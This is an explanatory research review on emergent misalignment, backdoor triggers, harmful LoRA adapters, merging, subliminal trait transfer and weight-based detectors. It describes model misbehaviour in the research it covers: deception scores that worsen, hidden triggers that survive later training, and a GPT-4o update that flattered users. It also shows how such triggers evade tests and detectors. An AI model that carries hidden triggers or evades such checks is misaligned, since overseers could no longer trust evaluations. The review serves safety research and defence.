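A small amount of further training can remove emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5 percent misaligned.

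The recovery was less complete on a wider set of tests. Every kind of misbehavior became less common, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from another subject apparently suppress the broad misbehavior but leave more of the insecure coding than examples of secure code do.

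Some reports of quick recovery may be largely due to the length of the good answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples realigned the model, and the second round of risky advice failed to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, recovery was much slower, and risky advice could misalign the model again after it had recovered.

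The paper doesn't report how much slower the recovery became, and it tested only one model, so we can't assume that length also explains the result with GPT-4o. The cycling result matters more for durability. The model's behavior depended largely on which set of examples came last, so neither state was permanent.

### Misbehavior that returns under a constraint

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent emergent misalignment by blocking the features linked to it. They found 20 features in one middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause and reduce misbehavior. While fine-tuning the model on bad financial advice, they added a penalty whenever one of these features moved in the harmful direction. After one pass through the data, 40 percent of answers were misaligned with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 2.8 percent under the strongest penalty, which also made 12 percent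 of answers incoherent.

With further training passes, the misbehavior gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when the researchers froze the later layers, so its return did not depend on those layers learning to work around the block. It disappeared when they replaced the blocked layer's activations with the original model's, which shows that the harmful signal was already present in that layer. They searched the layer again and found new features that could steer the model toward misbehavior. Blocking these as well kept misalignment lower, so training had evidently restored the behavior through features outside the original blocked set.

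All of this extra training used bad advice, so it constantly pushed the model toward such a route. The result doesn't show that misalignment will return on its own while a model trains on good examples.

### Behavior with and without a trigger

No experiment described here put the same harmful behavior into two copies of a model, one with a trigger and one without, and then gave both the same later training. That comparison would be the cleanest way to measure how much a trigger helps the behavior survive.

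The closest evidence is from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat. The model gave almost no bad answers to the eight questions that researchers usually use to detect emergent misalignment. Bad answers were about ten times as common when the prompt included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the original coding data.

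The rate with the instruction was still only 0.41 percent. Each condition had 2,400 answers, so roughly ten were bad with the instruction and one in the other condition, and most of the ten came from two questions. The later training had weakened the behavior in both conditions, though not equally.

The cue had a far greater effect when the good and bad examples were mixed in a single round of training. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mixture, fewer than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned, but 22.3 percent were when the prompt resembled the coding data. A model can fit all the examples in a mixture by learning when to behave badly. Later training on good examples can still weaken that rule, but a developer who dilutes bad data with good may unintentionally create a hidden trigger. Dubiński and colleagues cite a similar finding from 2025, when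 MacDiarmid and colleagues observed context-dependent misbehavior in a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The planted triggers in Zhan and colleagues' study kept 7 to 20 percent of their effect after later training, whereas training on good examples nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. This fits the idea that a trigger protects a behavior from training directly against it. But the planted behavior started at 100 percent, and the models and later training also differed, so how much a trigger protects a behavior remains unknown.

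### What a clean evaluation can show

Suppose a developer retrains a misaligned model, tests it, and finds that none of n independent answers is bad. The true rate of bad answers on similar prompts is then probably below 3/n, or about 0.4 percent for 800 answers. The test is weaker evidence about other questions, and 100 answers to each of eight questions are much weaker evidence about questions in general than answers to 800 different questions would be.

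A model that scores zero may also misbehave in ways the score doesn't measure. Domingues and colleagues gave their models the usual eight questions and separate tests of eight behaviors. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, but their discrimination score worsened by 0.18 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the worst possible result. Fine-tuning on one set of bad mathematics answers also left the usual score at zero but worsened the deception score by 0.31.

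Ordinary prompts reveal very little about a hidden trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models produced the harmful command in at most 0.06 percent of answers without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on tests of ability.

Developers who know what was in the training data can improve their tests by adding its distinctive features to the prompts, as Dubiński and colleagues did with the Python format. Activations may provide another warning. Wang and colleagues found that the feature for morally questionable characters became more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. But they knew which misbehavior to look for and had the original model for comparison. Someone who adapts another company's model may not know what to look for or have the original model.

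## Whether harmful deltas can be moved between models

If a useful delta works on later checkpoints of the same lineage, a harmful one should too, because the arithmetic of adding a delta and the condition on the Jacobian are the same for both. Someone could then train away a model's refusals or plant a trigger once and reuse the delta on each new release.

Some harmful deltas may transfer poorly, because a delta works best when later training has barely changed the model's responses to the relevant prompts. New releases usually come with new safety training, so a model's responses to harmful requests may change more between releases than its responses to programming requests. A delta that makes a model comply with harmful requests could therefore transfer less well than one that improves its programming. A delta for a behavior triggered by a rare phrase might transfer better, since ordinary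 training data don't contain the phrase. Both predictions are extrapolated from useful deltas, and there are few direct tests.

### Harmful adapters and unsafe ones

*LoRATK* (2024) is the most direct test. It reports that harmful adapters made on the Llama 2 base model still worked on Llama 2's chat version. One inserted the attacker's content 60 percent of the time and another did so 15 percent of the time, while clean adapters never did. So a harmful delta can carry over from a base model to its chat version despite the safety training in between. The two adapters also differed in how well they worked on the same pair of models, as the mathematics and programming adapters for Qwen did.

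Moving a delta from one release to the next is harder, and nobody seems to have published a test of this with a harmful delta. The same is true of moving deltas between separately pretrained models, where Son and colleagues moved only useful ones.

An adapter can also leave a model unsafe without containing anything harmful. Across seven base models, Arazzi and colleagues found that harmful requests succeeded 69.8 percent of the time with adapters trained only on professional material, and 1.4 percent of the time when the same material came with safety examples. These base models had never learned to refuse, so the gap measures the effect of leaving out safety examples and isn't evidence that harm moved between models. But the result is similar for someone who downloads such an adapter, because the combined model answers most harmful requests and nothing about the adapter indicates this.

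### Inheritance through merging

Merging combines the deltas of several fine-tuned models, often by averaging them. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested whether emergent misalignment survives merging. They used published LoRA adapters that cause this misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, some trained on bad medical advice and others on risky financial advice.

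An equal mix of the medical and financial adapters kept 95 percent of the two adapters' average broad misalignment in Qwen and 92 percent in Llama. An equal mix of a misaligned adapter and a harmless one kept about 1 percent.

A simple model can explain the difference. Suppose each misaligned delta has a shared part s, which causes the broad misalignment, and a part of its own, a₁ or a₂. Let b be the harmless delta. The two averages are

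```
two misaligned deltas:      ½(s + a₁) + ½(s + a₂)  =  s + ½(a₁ + a₂)
one misaligned, one not:    ½(s + a₁) + ½b         =  ½s + ½(a₁ + b)
```

The first average keeps all of s and the second keeps half. If misbehavior falls steeply as s shrinks, half of s may produce almost no misbehavior. The 1 percent figure would then be weak evidence about transfer, where someone adds the whole harmful delta to a model that has had other training.

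Merging with a harmless adapter also removed more of the broad misalignment than of the narrow behavior that came with it. At one mixing proportion, the medical version of Qwen kept 10 percent of its broad misalignment but 37 percent of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Across 28 comparisons, significantly more of the narrow behavior remained in 22, and significantly less in none. A merged model could therefore pass the usual questions about general misbehavior and still give dangerous advice in one field.

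These experiments equalized the sizes of the deltas before mixing them. Without that step, a small share of one strongly aligned adapter removed both behaviors. All the merges combined LoRA adapters made for the same checkpoint, so they give direct evidence about inheritance on one model but only indirect evidence about transfer to another.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that merged models may behave unsafely in ways that none of their parents did. Zhou and Rodolà's other experiment gives a little evidence against this, though it tested only one ability, which was not harmful. An adapter trained jointly on two tasks succeeded 23.7 percent of the time at extracting a word that another model was concealing. Merging two adapters, each trained on one of the tasks, gave at most 12.6 percent, so merging did not reproduce the result of joint training.

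Merging can also weaken safety training when neither model is harmful. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tests instruct models merged with their own base models. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. This is plausible for toxic text but less clear for misuse, because a merged model might follow instructions much better than the base model while refusing less than the instruct model. Neither test measured compliance with harmful requests.

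### Moving an activation direction

Some experiments that seem to move misalignment between models don't change the weights. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (July 2026), Drake and Eberstadt computed a direction from the difference between a Qwen2.5 model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They added this direction to the activations of another checkpoint that shared only its pretraining with the first. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83 percent of the time, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions of the same size. For comparison, fine-tuning a Qwen2.5-32B instruct model on insecure code with LoRA gave 3.4 percent.

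The effect was small but appeared in all three training runs that produced enough misaligned answers to define a direction. This suggests that a direction for misalignment found in one model still partly represents misalignment in other models of the same lineage.

This result doesn't show that the fine-tuning delta would work on the second model. A fixed change to activations can sometimes be rewritten as a small weight change, as with the refusal directions described earlier, but that weight change is not the one fine-tuning made. Drake and Eberstadt also pushed a smaller model along a misalignment direction while training it on code, which produced no more misalignment than a random push. In a model trained on bad medical advice, pushing away from the direction during training raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24 to 50 percent. A direction that causes misbehavior in a running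 model is therefore a poor description of how training changes the weights.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found a similar mismatch in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Removing a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in its training data. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients had no effect. Three attempts to remove the misalignment by editing the weights after fine-tuning also failed.

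Findings conflict on whether models misaligned by different data share a direction. Nadaf compared published adapters for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and found a cosine similarity of 0.90 between their activation directions, against a baseline of 0.11. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that when a version of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice had the direction from an insecure-code version removed, it became more misaligned, the opposite of what a shared direction would predict. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment.

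The choice of measure explains some of this. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look similar. When Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this, the similarity between their financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04, and the most similar pair, code and medicine, reached only 0.27. Nadaf's baseline of 0.11 makes it unlikely that the same problem explains all of the 0.90, so the models and training data probably matter too.

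### Passing a trait through training data

A trait can also pass from one model to another without anyone copying a delta. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a student model on the lists. The student still acquired the trait. They called this subliminal learning. It worked when the teacher and student started from the same model, but not when their starting weights were independent.

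Their explanation depends on that shared start. Suppose the teacher's weights are θ₀ + δ, the student's are θ₀, and the student takes one small step toward the teacher's outputs on some inputs. If J is the Jacobian on those inputs, the outputs differ by about Jδ. With a squared-error loss and step size η, the student's weights move by

```
step ≈ η JᵀJδ,    so    step · δ ≈ η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0
```

The student's step can't point away from the teacher's delta, even when the inputs are unrelated to owls. If the student starts from different weights, its Jacobian is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

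*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) supports the account with an experiment that adds random noise to the models' weights. Noise should weaken the signal if it travels through meaningful associations between owls and numbers, but strengthen it if it travels through accidental connections shared by teacher and student, because noise adds more of those. Noise made the effect 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. But teacher and student always received the same noise, so they stayed identical, and the experiment couldn't show whether a trait can pass between different models.

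An October 2026 study shows that they can. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small language models that shared some parts of their history and not others. "Starting weights" in the table means the random weights before pretraining. The middle column gives the share of students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student. The last column gives the median gain among those students, in percentage points of probability:

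| Teacher and student | Above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
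| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so it doesn't require models to start from the same weights. The medians leave out students that did not beat the controls, so they overstate the typical gain. In Pythia, the strongest transfers between different models often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

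Part of the signal was how often each number appeared in the teacher's lists, which a student can learn from the text without the teacher's weights. Tang and colleagues replaced the lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. In Pythia, these new lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect between copies of the same model, but in OLMo they produced only 5 to 36 percent.

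They also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a common way to train a small model from a larger one. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage. This method trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for animal names even when the text contains none. When they excluded those names from a version of this training, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter Pythia to a 410-million-parameter one.

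These results remove one argument for the basin account, which was that subliminal learning seemed to pass traits only between models with matching weights. Traits can also pass between models of different sizes, whose weights can't be connected by a straight line. Even the Pythia models with the same starting weights probably don't share a basin, if they resemble the image classifiers that Frankle and colleagues trained from identical random weights in different data orders. The results don't refute the basin account, because it concerns adding a delta without training, while a subliminal student gets its delta by training from its own weights. Matching weights still help a great deal when the student is trained only on numbers, as the first row of each family shows.

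A harmful trait might therefore carry over to a model on which the harmful delta itself would not work. This is an extrapolation from the study, which covered preferences for animals, trees and colors.

### Checking a delta for signs of harm

If harmful fine-tuning moves weights in a recognizable direction, a developer could detect it without running the model. In the work that introduced contrastive weight steering, researchers tested this on emergent misalignment. They made a weight direction for "evil" behavior and measured its cosine similarity to the deltas of models fine-tuned on harmful and harmless data. With a few exceptions, the similarity predicted which models had trained on data that causes misalignment.

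The method's main attraction is that nobody had to find a prompt that made the models misbehave. But the researchers doubt that a single number, which may be unreliable, would be of much practical use. They made the direction from misbehavior that people can recognize, so it may miss subtler kinds. It would also miss misbehavior that a model reasons its way into while answering, if training had not pushed the weights toward a bad character.

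Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, use reference points on both sides. For each model they make one set of deltas by training it to comply with harmful requests, and others by training it to refuse them or to do ordinary tasks. With μ_C for the average harmful delta and μ_N for the average of the others, they approximate an unknown delta as

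δ ≈ c μ_C + n μ_N

where neither coefficient can be negative, and score it as c / (c + n). A delta that fits best with c = 0.3 and n = 0.9 scores 0.25. The score is not an estimate of the share of harmful training examples, but it rises with that share. Across 760 LoRA adapters for four models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.986 to 0.992.

One control used pairs of models trained on the same harmful prompts, one with compliant answers and the other with refusals. The score separated the two kinds of model almost perfectly (0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the score reflects what the models learned to do with the prompts, not just exposure to them.

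The method failed on models with a hidden trigger for toxic answers, which tended to score as less harmful than clean models (0.232 on the same scale). Adding reference deltas with that trigger raised the result to 0.721, but a hosting company won't usually have examples of the trigger it is looking for.

The harmful direction also depends on the training method. In three of the four models, the harmful direction from LoRA had a cosine similarity of 0.006 or less to the one from full fine-tuning, though references from one method still ranked deltas from the other well. With hundreds of millions of weights, even a similarity that small may be far above chance, but a simple comparison with one known direction could easily miss it.

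Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, reports a worse failure in a detector that perfectly separated healthy adapters from ones trained with reversed preferences. When tested on adapters made by writing activation directions straight into the weights, the detector rated every one as healthier than every reversed-preference adapter. These new adapters made the model produce broken text and would not have been useful to an attacker, but the result still shows that a detector can be confidently wrong about a method it was not trained on.

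### Releases, adapter hubs and updates

The risk a portable harmful delta would add depends on how much work it would save. Removing refusals already takes little effort, since ten harmful examples can undo most of them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. A delta that did the same for the next release would save them little. Portability matters more for changes that are hard to make, such as a carefully hidden trigger, and for harm that spreads because nobody knows it is there.

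Open weights make such harm hard to undo. When outside testers found that a 2025 update to GPT-4o encouraged self-harm and flattered users excessively, OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because people would keep their copies. Casper and colleagues also note that different people often modify an open model over many rounds, and any of them could introduce a harmful change. This complicates weight-based checks. The method of Bao and colleagues needs a trusted starting checkpoint, and they have tested it only on supervised fine-tuning, not on models that have been through several kinds of training.

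Checking weights is attractive to sites that host adapters because it scales. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) argues that other defenses don't scale, partly because hosts rarely have the original training data. Its detector separated adapters with hidden triggers from clean ones in three model architectures. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) proposes screening uploaded image adapters with detectors trained entirely on harmless ones, so a safety team never has to make illegal material. Paul's result is a reason to recheck such detectors whenever a new way of making adapters becomes popular.

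Checking each adapter separately isn't enough when users combine them. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that a test of one component describes the merged model only if the other components share the tested behavior. Users often can't know whether they do, because public adapters tend to have little documentation, as *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) found when trying to reuse them. It is safer to test the exact combination that will run and to include questions from each adapter's field, because broad questions may miss harm that remains in those fields.

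A developer who releases a new version of a model can't assume that the update disables harmful adapters made for the old version, or that safety adapters will keep working. The developer should retest both kinds on the new weights, which takes far less computation than retraining the adapters.
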